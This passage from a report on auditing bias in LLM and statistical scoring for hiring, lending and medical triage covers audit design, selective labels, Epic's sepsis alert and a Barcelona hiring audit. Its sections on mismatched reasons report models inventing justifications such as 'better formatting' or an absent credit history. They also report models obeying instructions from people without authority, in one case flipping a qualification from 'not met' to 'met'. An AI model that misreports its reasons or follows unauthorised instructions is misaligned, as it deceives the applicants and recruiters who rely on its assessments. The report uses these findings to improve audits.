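The 13 later models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by as much as 3.0 points in Llama 3.1 8B. Similarly, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while most later models favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to train bias out of their models first overshot and then settled near neutral, as GPT-5.4 mini had no clear gap by race or gender. That is plausible, but they didn't test the training itself, and their comparison includes only one earlier model.

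### Why earlier audits disagreed

Audits published between 2023 and 2025 disagreed about the direction of bias. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) lists two that found models favoured women and minorities and three that found models penalised minority applicants, even though all five presented applications one at a time. Another audit found that models favoured some groups when comparing candidates but penalised the same groups when setting salaries. The studies used different models, applications, signals and measures, so comparing them cannot show why their results differed.

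The model's age is one possible explanation. Another is context, since the gaps Karvonen and Marks found mostly appeared after they added details about the employer. How an application signals a person's group matters too. Lerman and Dover stated each borrower's age, gender and religion outright, whereas a name only hints at a group, and a model may not infer the group from it. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) tested how models guessed users' race from prompts containing various signals of being Black. How often they guessed "Black" varied sharply with the signal and the model. When the prompt contained no signal, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 guessed that nearly every user was white, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown". So an application without a name is not always a neutral baseline.

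A fourth explanation came from FairFund-Bench, a 2026 test by Martin Lukk in which models allocated charitable aid. The same models favoured minority applicants when they rated appeals one at a time, but penalised some minority applicants when they ranked appeals side by side. If that reversal were general, much of the disagreement between audits would come from whether they asked models to rate applicants individually or rank them against each other.

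### Hiring, lending and triage in three formats

Vohra and Ravikiran tested this in hiring, consumer lending and emergency triage, where staff decide how urgently each patient needs care. They took 12 invented profiles for each area and attached 40 names to every profile, five for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. In all, they sent 40,726 requests to five models, of which two had public weights (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3) and three did not (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro). They used three formats:

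- a rating from 1 to 5
- a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to shortlist the applicant
- a ranking of four applications, with ties allowed

In some rankings, the same profile appeared under four names, which made the purpose of the test obvious. In others, the researchers disguised the test by using applications of different quality. They rotated the names so that each racial group appeared equally often at every quality level and in every list position.

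In the main test, which the researchers had fixed in advance, the gap between Black and white job applicants did not change direction between rating and ranking. The estimated difference between formats was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17. The researchers also planned 36 comparisons, covering four groups, three areas and three formats. One or two of these would pass the usual 5% test by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests, and none of the 36 passed.

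A small effect may still exist in the ratings. The models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher than white applicants in hiring and 0.045 points higher in lending, and both intervals excluded zero before the correction. This difference did not carry over to decisions. The models shortlisted 56% of applicants overall, and the rates for Black and white applicants differed by 0.2 percentage points.

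### How large a gap the audit could have missed

An audit that is too small or too crude can miss a real difference. To test for this, Vohra and Ravikiran added disparities of known size to the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. It estimated 0.48 for a disparity of 0.50 and 0.19 for one of 0.25. For disparities of 0.10 and 0.05, it estimated 0.08 and 0.03, but neither estimate was distinguishable from zero. The method could detect large disparities but could not reliably detect ones as small as those in dispute.

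Equivalence tests, in which researchers choose a gap that would matter and check whether the data rule it out, gave stronger evidence. Vohra and Ravikiran used the published effects for charitable aid, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 rank positions. They ruled out a 0.090-point gap in ratings in all three areas, though only narrowly in hiring, where the limit was 0.084 points.

For rankings, they could rule out a penalty as large as the published one only in hiring. Their first sample of hiring rankings could not rule out a penalty of up to 0.174 positions. After seeing that result, they collected another 12,000 placements, which lowered the limit to 0.052. The smallest gap they could reliably detect was 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so a penalty as large as the published one could have gone unnoticed in either.

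### List order and recognised tests

In the disguised rankings, the applicant listed first gained 0.11 positions on average. Measured in standard deviations, this effect was about twice the largest demographic effect (0.094 against 0.049), but the estimates are too uncertain to be sure which is larger.

Vohra and Ravikiran also showed the models their earlier requests and asked what the purpose had been. The models identified every undisguised ranking as a test of fairness when given a list of options, and 89% of these rankings when answering in their own words. They had also tied all four applicants in every undisguised ranking. But they did the same when the applicants differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't by themselves show that models behave better when they recognise a test. The instructions allowed ties, and identical applications deserve them, so an undisguised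 side-by-side comparison doesn't measure bias.

Estimates of how often models recognise a fairness test also depend on how the question is worded. Given a list of options, the models labelled 70% of the disguised rankings as fairness tests, but they gave the same label to 74% of control rankings that contained no demographic contrast. When the question was open-ended, they identified 2% of the disguised rankings as fairness tests. Most of the apparent recognition therefore came from offering "fairness test" as an answer.

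The researchers nearly reported a bias that didn't exist. When they reworded the instructions, one version seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points. A scheduling error had attached Black-sounding names to weaker applications, and when the researchers compared the same applications, the effect fell to 0.01. An auditor who draws a subsample can easily make the same mistake and take the result for discrimination.

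### Whether the model picks the better candidate

A screener that drew lots would pass every test described so far. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, therefore built pairs of résumés in which they knew who was better qualified. They started with 186 job descriptions, mostly for technology firms, and used language models to do the writing:

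1. A model listed the required and preferred qualifications for the job.
2. It wrote a base résumé that met exactly the required ones.
3. It made a stronger version by adding one to three preferred qualifications, or a weaker one by removing one to three required ones.
4. For equal pairs, it reworded the base résumé, and the researchers gave the two copies names or memberships that suggested different races or genders.

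Let P(a, b) be the model's choice between candidates a and b, where it may also abstain. S is the set of unequal pairs, each with a better candidate c⁺ and a weaker one c⁻, and E is the set of equal pairs. The expression 1[…] equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The two measures are

criterion validity = (1/|S|) × Σ 1[P(c⁺, c⁻) = c⁺]

discriminant validity = (1/|E|) × Σ 1[P(a, b) = abstain].

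Criterion validity is the share of unequal pairs in which the model picks the better candidate. Discriminant validity is the share of equal pairs in which it declines to choose. Where the table gives a range, the lower figure is for résumés written by Claude and the higher figure is for those written by Gemini.

| Model | Criterion validity, one qualification apart | Criterion validity, three apart | Discriminant validity, software engineers | Discriminant validity, nurse practitioners |
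|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 | 0.83–0.90 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82–0.88 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.73–0.84 | 0.95–0.99 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.74–0.82 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.66–0.73 | 0.91–0.95 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64–0.67 | 0.73–0.81 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.50–0.59 | 0.86–0.97 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
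| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44–0.50 | 0.76–0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Neither measure is very informative alone. A model that always abstained would have a discriminant validity of 1 and a criterion validity of 0, and Llama 3.3 70B tends toward this pattern. Llama 3.1 8B abstains too rarely. It picked one of two equally qualified software engineers 82% of the time, so irrelevant details or chance decided most of those pairs.

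When one candidate was stronger, 93% of the median model's errors were abstentions and 7% were choices of the weaker candidate. If a recruiter reviews the undecided pairs, the abstentions take time to resolve but exclude nobody. But many ranking tools don't allow ties. When Castleman and colleagues forced a choice between equal candidates, the models selected white men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. Results by race are less certain when abstention is allowed, because the paper's figures for race and gender among software engineers are identical, probably through a copying error.

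The known answers are also debatable. In one pair, the better candidate had a computer science degree and the other listed no education, and seven of eight models abstained. The researchers count this as an error, but the advertisement accepted "equivalent practical experience", so abstaining may have been reasonable. With real résumés from an online forum, edited in the same way, criterion validity for software engineers fell by 0.09 on average. The figures in the table are therefore probably optimistic.

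### Six ways to ask for a judgment

Roy and colleagues used a similar method to test how much the format of the question affects models' judgments. For each of 14 roles in India, from backend engineer to orthopaedic surgeon, they made a baseline résumé, seven versions with required qualifications removed and seven with preferred ones added, or 210 résumés in all. Four models judged them in six formats: pass or fail, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés and a ranking of four.

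The next table shows the percentage of roles in which removing three required qualifications lowered the model's average judgment over repeated runs.

| Model | Pass or fail | 1 to 5 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 36% | 71% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 14% | 71% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79% | 93% | 100% |

Removing the three required qualifications from one backend engineer's application lowered MiniMax-M3's average score from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted every version every time, so the requirements had no effect on its decision. A checklist may not solve this, because MiniMax-M3 detected only 26% of the removals, compared with 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

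Scores aren't comparable between models. The cutoff that best matched each model's own pass-or-fail decisions ranged from 53 for MiniMax-M3 to 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. A score of 60 would usually mean a pass from MiniMax-M3 and a fail from the other two.

The order of the résumés had a larger effect than in Vohra and Ravikiran's test, and in the opposite direction. All four models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and Nemotron-3-Ultra did so 58% more often. When the stronger résumé came first, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it less than half the time. Because the same position doesn't always have the advantage, an employer has to run each comparison in both orders and treat a changed answer as undecided.

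Names mostly had no effect on scores. Surnames associated with India's officially disadvantaged castes and tribes made no significant difference. With names from five other ethnic groups, three models showed no significant differences, but Nemotron-3-Ultra showed 29 significant differences between combinations of ethnic group and gender. It gave the same orthopaedic surgeon a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. Human specialists checked a sample of the résumé pairs and agreed with the order treated as correct in 80% of their judgments.

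### Separating permissible from impermissible paths

Swapping names on identical résumés measures only the effect of the name. Among real applicants, gender and race are linked to experience, education and address, and any of these can lead a screener to select groups at different rates. American employment law may permit a gap that arises from qualifications the job requires, but not one that arises from using a name or address as a stand-in for race. Some legally required audits rely on comparing selection rates, which cannot distinguish between these two kinds of gap.

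To separate them, Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, generated 60,884 résumés for five occupations from American population statistics, so that men and women differed in experience and education roughly as they do in the workforce. They then divided the effect of gender or race on a model's score into parts:

total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies.

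Qualifications here means education and years of experience, and proxies means name and state of residence. The estimate for the qualifications part is the average of two calculations of how the average score would change if women had the education and experience they would have had as men. The first calculation keeps names and states fixed, and the second starts with them already changed, because the order of the changes can affect the result.

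Direct and indirect effects can cancel out. Suppose men score 2 points higher because they have more years of experience, but the model also gives women 2 extra points for being women. The average scores are then equal, and an audit of outcomes shows no difference. Yu and colleagues found that the effects cancelled out in 6 of 120 tests, each combining an occupation, a résumé format, a characteristic and a model. In 53 tests, both qualifications and proxies had clear effects. Adding a photo noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

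They also found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 tests in which the résumé did not indicate the applicant's gender or race. This is odd because a model can respond only to the text it is given. The most likely explanation is that names and other entries carry information that the statistical categories miss. If so, part of the "direct" effect should be counted as a proxy effect. The researchers have not yet tested their method on a model with a deliberately planted bias, which would show how accurately it separates the paths. An employer would also have to defend what it counts as a qualification, since years of experience may be necessary for one job but only customary for another.

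### Patients and mortgage applicants

Medical audits have also disagreed, and their results seem to depend on which patient characteristic the auditors change. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises an experiment by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social description. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessment six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients. They recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients.

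Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, found no such pattern for race and sex. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, using labels or names to indicate four races and two sexes. None of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction, and every difference in rated pain was smaller than one point on a scale from 0 to 10. They are less certain about opioids because their first study could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more. The same white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration.

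Social circumstances may affect these models more than race does. Young and Matthews cite an earlier triage audit in which homelessness, substance use and psychiatric history changed patients' priority in harmful ways, but race, language and insurance did not. *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) found that three models changed the urgency they assigned to identical symptoms when the prompt stated the patient's socioeconomic status, though a postcode alone had a reliable effect only in Gemini Flash. Not every such difference is an error, since a doctor might have good reason to treat a homeless patient differently, for example if the patient has nowhere to recover.

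Part of any difference an audit measures may be random variation. Young and Matthews describe a clinical system that changed its decision in 8.7% of identical repeated requests, and in 17.9% of requests about caution with controlled drugs. If changing a patient's race altered 9% of such a system's decisions, the auditor would have no evidence that race was the cause.

In lending, *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found much larger gaps than Vohra and Ravikiran did. The researchers made 8,373 pairs from real American mortgage applications that lenders had refused. One version kept the applicant's own neighbourhood, where many residents were Black, Hispanic or Asian, and the other moved the applicant to a mostly white neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's income, debt ratio and loan stayed the same. For Hispanic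 neighbourhoods in New York, Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7% of the original versions and 34.0% of the relocated versions. Its average gap across five states was 12 percentage points.

The same model showed the strongest preference for Black-sounding names in Gao and colleagues' hiring audit, so the direction of a model's bias can change with the task.

The test was harsh in some respects, because the prompt stated the percentage of minority residents, which a lender could leave out, and gave no credit score, so the models had little other information. All four were small open models, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran used large recent ones and signalled race only through names. Instructions did not reliably reduce the gap. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 points to 5.6, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1.

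### Reasons that don't match the decision

Refused applicants need to know the reason so they can fix the problem or dispute it. Agarwal and colleagues asked the models to choose from nine standard reasons for refusing a mortgage, and found disparities in the reasons even where the decisions were nearly equal. Mistral 7B refused the two versions of each application at almost the same rate. But among New York applications that it refused in both versions, it gave the unexplained reason "Other" for 51.3% of those in Hispanic neighbourhoods and 7.7% of those in white ones. A finance-trained version of Llama cited poor credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods, although the prompt contained no credit history. Across the four models, the gap in "Other" became more common when they were instructed to avoid discrimination.

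Castleman and colleagues found similar made-up reasons in hiring. Some models described two candidates as equally qualified and then chose one for "better formatting", although the formatting was alike. Other explanations left out the factor that affected the decision. The triage models that responded to socioeconomic status mostly did not mention it, and Claude 4 Sonnet never mentioned race or gender when explaining its decisions on the résumés that Karvonen and Marks examined.

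Roy and colleagues also tested models with instructions from people who had no authority to change the decision. Clear permission rules and separating résumé text from instructions reduced compliance, by amounts that varied with the model. In all 93 cases in which such an instruction reversed a decision, a new fault appeared in the justification, compared with 8 of 2,098 cases in which the decision stood. The faults in the reversed cases are not very surprising, because the résumé had not changed and the reasons had to either misstate it or contradict the new decision. The misstatements are the practical danger. In one example, the model changed a missing qualification from "not met" to "met", and a recruiter who read only the assessment would have found nothing wrong.

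Checking each stated reason against the application would catch an invented credit problem or a missing qualification, but not a factor that influenced the decision and was left out of the reasons. To detect that, the auditor has to change the suspected factor and see whether the decision changes.

### What an audit needs, and what it leaves open

An employer or lender should audit the exact model version, instructions and output format that it uses. The audit should use several names for each group, because a single name may have associations of its own, and repeat some identical requests to measure noise. It should also include a deliberately planted disparity, to confirm that the audit can detect one, and pairs of applications in which one candidate is known to be better.

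An audit with more pairs can detect smaller gaps. In Gao and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the two names received different decisions in 5.8% of pairs. At that rate, an auditor needs about 1,100 independent pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 2 percentage points, and about 18,000 for a gap of half a point. If a firm screens a million people, half from each group, a half-point gap means 2,500 fewer favorable decisions for one group. A report of "no bias found" should therefore state the largest gap consistent with the data.

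Even a large audit with invented applications cannot show who would have done the job well or repaid the loan, because invented people have no outcomes. It also cannot show how many real applicants from each group will pass, because that depends on their qualifications. Most of the audits described here also tested a model on its own, with a short prompt. A commercial hiring product adds a parser, a search step and hard filters, and the recruiter may look only at the top of the list. Any of these can exclude an applicant whom the model would have treated fairly, so the auditor also has to submit test applications through the employer's ordinary application form and follow them to the recruiter's screen.

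## What outcome records show about scores in use

Only records of what happened to real people can show whether a score predicts outcomes. To check a score, an analyst compares each person's score on the day of the decision with their outcome after a fixed period, such as a year. Analysts call this validation, or external validation when the people come from a lender, hospital or period whose data was not used to build the score. They measure calibration and ranking accuracy (AUC), both described earlier. The arithmetic is easy, but organisations record outcomes for only some of the people they score, and sometimes record the wrong outcome.

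### How missing outcomes make a score look better

Suppose a lender's officers decided 1,000 applications last year after reading each applicant's bank statements. The lender wants to replace the officers with a score that doesn't use bank statements, and it tests the score on last year's applicants. A real lender would not have the data in the table's last column.

| Score | Applicants | Approved | Approved, defaulted | Declined | Declined, would have defaulted |
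|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 500 | 400 | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| 0.30 | 500 | 200 | 60 | 300 | 140 |

Among approved applicants, 10% of those with a score of 0.10 defaulted, as did 30% of those with a score of 0.30, so the score seems perfectly calibrated. Among all applicants, the default rates at those scores are 20% and 40%, and the AUC is 0.62, compared with 0.66 among approved applicants. The officers had used the bank statements to reject many of the riskiest applicants at each score, so part of the score's apparent accuracy came from their decisions.

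If the lender replaces the officers and approves everyone with a score of 0.10, it expects 10% of them to default, but 20% do. If it gains 1,000 on each repaid loan and loses 3,000 on each default, it makes an average of 200 per loan instead of the expected 600.

If the lender had used the score alone last year, everyone with the same score would have received the same decision. The default rate at 0.10 would then be right, but the lender would not know how often applicants at 0.30 default.

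Missing outcomes also distort comparisons between groups. If the loan officers were stricter with one group, more of its defaults would be missing from the records, and the group would look safer than it is. Liu and colleagues cite research which found that testing lending algorithms on approved applicants systematically misstates their accuracy and fairness for the full population.

Retraining on such records can entrench the error. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a toy case in which a model accepts only one type of applicant, all of whom turn out well. The model that looks best on those records is always the most extreme one allowed, because the records contain no outcomes for rejected applicants that could count against it.

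Selective labels also affect medical testing, child welfare and hiring, among other fields listed in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024). *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but are hidden from those that never occur. A later test can show whether an untested patient has the disease, but a declined loan applicant has no repayment record to find because there was no loan.

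### Recovering the missing outcomes

Lenders commonly use reject inference, estimating how declined applicants would have behaved. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) lists several versions, including extrapolation and reweighting. To extrapolate, the analyst fits a model to approved applicants and uses it to fill in outcomes for the others. In the example, this assigns 10 defaults to the 100 declined applicants with a score of 0.10, although 60 would have defaulted. To reweight, the analyst counts each of the 400 approved applicants at that score as 1.25 people, which gives 50 defaults instead of the true 100. Both methods assume that approved and declined people with the same recorded details would have behaved alike, which is false if the officers used something the records leave out.

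De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when no relevant information is missing. For instance, if officers declined everyone with a recent bankruptcy, the analyst has no approved applicants with one to give extra weight to. Their method uses cases that experts decide consistently, so it helps only if the experts are right when they agree.

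Differences between strict and lenient decision-makers can serve as a natural experiment. Suppose a lender randomly assigns 1,000 applications to each of two officers. The strict officer approves 600, of whom 60 default, and the lenient officer approves 900, of whom 135 default. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would have approved, plus 300 more applicants near the cutoff, those 300 account for the extra 75 defaults, a rate of 25%. The lender still doesn't know how many of the 100 applicants the lenient officer rejected would have defaulted, so the default rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 13.5% to 23.5%.

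The 25% estimate requires that applicants be randomly assigned to officers and that officers differ only in how far down the same list they approve. Officers must also not affect repayment, for example by offering different terms. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) works out when differences between decision-makers give an exact answer, calls the necessary assumptions overly strong, and derives ranges for when they fail.

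A lender can avoid most of these assumptions by accepting some applicants at random. If the lender in the first example had approved 100 of its 400 declined applicants by lottery, about 50 would have defaulted. Each of the 100 represents four of the 400, so the lender would estimate 200 defaults among the 400, give or take roughly 35. The lender would lose about 100,000 in total on the 100 loans. It could reduce the loss by giving the riskiest applicants a smaller chance of approval, as long as everyone had some chance and the lender recorded it. The method also harms borrowers who take on debts they can't repay. A hospital can do something similar at less risk by giving a harmless test to a random sample of the patients its score marks as healthy.

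### Noisier scores for people with thin files

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, addressed selective labels using the credit reports of 50 million Americans. They tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default among all mortgage applicants, including those who didn't get one. They counted applicants as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on another debt, such as a car loan or credit card, within two years. More than 90% of applicants had at least one other loan or card. Among people who did get a mortgage, this measure was highly correlated with mortgage default, but nobody can confirm that the same holds for those who were refused.

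The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. The score was therefore a noisier signal of risk for these groups. A lender that relies on a noisy score turns away more people who would have repaid and approves more who will default.

Blattner and Nelson then tested whether the gap arose because the model was trained mostly on white and better-off borrowers and so fit others badly. They trained separate models for each group and also gave smaller groups more weight, but neither change reduced the gap much. Differences in the credit files, such as few loans, a short history or past defaults, explained about half of it. A file with few accounts is called a thin file, and it can stay thin because someone who is refused credit has no chance to build a record of repaying it.

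Blattner and Nelson also used a natural experiment. American regulators periodically examine whether banks serve their whole community, and banks lend more freely just before an examination. Blattner and Nelson used the extra loans to measure how applicants near the cutoff repay. They then put these results into a model of the mortgage market and estimated that equally precise scores would cut the gaps in approval rates by about half. The estimate comes from a simulation that holds the rest of the market fixed, and they had to infer applicants' race and income.

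*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) examined who gains when mortgage lenders switch from traditional models to machine learning. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain than other borrowers. In a simple model of the market, differences in interest rates grew both between groups and within them, mainly because flexible models find finer patterns of risk. Inferring a borrower's race from other data played a smaller part, so preventing it would leave most of the increase in place.

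### Bank-account data and newer models

If thin files cause the noise, new data should help more than a better model. Zhao and Cochran (2025), in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, tested both for FinRegLab, an American nonprofit. They added bank-account records, which show income, spending, balances and overdrafts, to ordinary credit data on 424,546 people who had opened a credit account in 2018 or early 2019. They compared logistic regression, the traditional method, with XGBoost.

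| Model | AUC | Approved at a 3% risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, credit data | 0.865 | 65.2% |
| Logistic regression, credit and bank data | 0.868 | 65.7% |
| XGBoost, credit data | 0.883 | 67.7% |
| XGBoost, credit and bank data | 0.885 | 68.2% |

The better model helped more than the new data did, contrary to that expectation. The XGBoost models also approved at least 9% fewer people who later defaulted than the matching logistic models did. Predictions improved for every income, credit history and racial group that Zhao and Cochran examined. This is compatible with Fuster and colleagues' results, because every group can gain even if some gain less than others.

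But the study was a poor test of the thin-file problem. Everyone in it already had a bank account and a loan, and few had thin files. Estimates cited in the report suggest that about 69 million Americans have a thin file or none. The study also left out people whom every lender had refused, though it included some whom one lender had rejected and another approved. The test loans came from the same 12 months as the training loans, so the results don't show how the models would perform in a recession. JPMorgan Chase and Capital One supported the work.

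*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.840 on 1,559 thin-file borrowers in a public dataset, compared with 0.782 for logistic regression. Over the whole test set, the gain over logistic regression was only 0.015. Only about 37 of the thin-file borrowers (2.4%) defaulted, so the thin-file AUC could easily be off by 0.08 in either direction. The expected calibration error was 0.028, which the paper presents as good, although it is larger than the default rate. That default rate is also suspiciously low, because 14.1% of all borrowers in the test set defaulted. The original lenders may have approved only the safest people with thin files.

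*FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History* (Chioda, Gertler and colleagues, 2024) studied Mexicans with no ordinary credit score who had applied for a credit card linked to Rappi, a delivery app. The researchers' model had an AUC of 0.752, and its inputs included the applicant's type of phone, email provider and delivery orders. Separate models reached 0.707 for people who had placed at most two orders and 0.777 for those with at least 27, so a short history on the app makes predictions less accurate, much as a thin credit file does.

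The company had used simple rules to approve only 136,062 of the 686,277 applicants in the sample, and the researchers had repayment data only for those it approved. The test is therefore weak evidence about the other 80%, which include the people a lender would have to accept to expand credit. In an updated version of the paper, Blumenstock, Chioda and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained to predict profit earned about as much as one trained to predict default, so default was a good proxy for profit for this lender.

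Some banks may already be creating the missing records. Jagtiani, Lemieux and Goldstein (2025), in *Fintech Innovations in Banking*, found that American banks with fintech partners gave larger credit card limits to people with low or missing credit scores.

### A sepsis alert before and after its revision

Epic Systems sells record-keeping software to American hospitals, and hundreds of them used its built-in sepsis alert. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the alert on 38,455 hospital stays. The alert's AUC was 0.63, lower than the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At the threshold tested, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and was triggered in 18% of all stays.

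Results at other hospitals varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83 in outside tests. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's models, not just the one for sepsis, were less accurate and less consistent in outside tests than in the company's own.

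Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list likely reasons for the first version's failure. That version used antibiotics as a predictor, but doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection. The outcome labels used to judge it were also not clinical. Epic released a second version in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, this version replaces the fixed formula with decision trees, predicts sepsis as clinically defined, and learns from each hospital's past patients.

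Wong and colleagues compared the versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The table shows results for the new one.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

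The new version did better at every site. The old one had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7–14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. But each hospital still needs its own test, because if Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed more than 40% of the cases in the test.

The last row of the table matters because the new model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. The researchers therefore left out patients who developed sepsis before then. Those patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so an alert that caught 60% of the remaining cases caught only about 42% of all cases.

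Results also depend on whether one counts patients or individual scores. The software produces a new score every 15 minutes, and a typical Michigan patient had 93. If each score has to predict whether sepsis will begin in the next 12 hours, Michigan's AUC drops to 0.75. Across the four sites, staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts for each real case.

The recorded outcome depends on what staff do. Under the clinical definition, a patient has sepsis only if someone ordered both a laboratory culture and antibiotics, so the records omit anyone whose sepsis went untreated. An alert may also prompt a doctor to place those orders, which would make the alert appear correct. Early treatment might instead keep a patient from meeting the definition, so a useful warning would count as a false alarm. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, and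 all four systems had used the old alerts before. Both facts make a large distortion less likely but don't rule it out.

An old model can also stay in use after a revised one is released. Epic reported in August 2025 that 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the original.

### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

A model can also predict its proxy well and still fail because the proxy is a poor substitute for the target. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The target was medical need, but the score predicted the next year's medical costs. Black and white patients with the same score later had similar costs, so an ordinary validation would not have revealed a problem.

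The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because they had poorer access to care. At the score that automatically qualified someone for the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers estimated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

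The researchers then worked with the developer to train the model on a combination of health and cost. This reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. But recorded chronic conditions are a proxy for illness, because a doctor has to diagnose them. People who rarely see a doctor may be sicker than their records show, so the remaining gap could be larger than it appears.

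The researchers found the problem because they had diagnoses and laboratory results as well as cost records, and could check the score against a different measure of need. No test on cost records alone could have revealed it. A lender can similarly check a default score against profits, as in the Mexican study, but an employer often has no second measure.

### A public employment service in seven stages

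For most hiring systems, the available records show only who got through. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment service, using about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022. Each record pairs one candidate with one vacancy. The process has seven stages:

1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The service assigns it to an analyst.
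3. The analyst turns the requirements into keywords and filters.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform.
5. The platform returns matching profiles.
6. The analyst chooses a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and decides.

Overall, women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But when the audit separated the types of job, it found differences between women's and men's shortlisting rates. The impact ratio here is women's shortlisting rate divided by men's. American practitioners often treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning.

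| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

The gap between men and women was widest at ages 46 to 55, where 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men reached a shortlist. The records contained nobody aged 55 or over, although that group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Their absence could be due to low registration, the analysts' searches or data preparation. An impact ratio can't reveal it, because a group with no candidates has no selection rate.

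The overall parity is in hiring and the disparities are in shortlisting, which partly explains the contrast. Employers may have hired a larger share of shortlisted women than of shortlisted men. The hiring data may also be incomplete, because the service does not systematically record what happens after it sends a shortlist.

The audit also cannot show who or what caused the gaps. TalentClue lets analysts filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded which filters they used, and the vendor did not disclose how the platform ranks candidates. The data contain no skills or work experience, so differences in background could explain some of the gaps. About 24% of records also lack the candidate's gender. The audit's significance tests treat records as independent, but the same person can appear in many of them, so the results are less certain than the tests imply.

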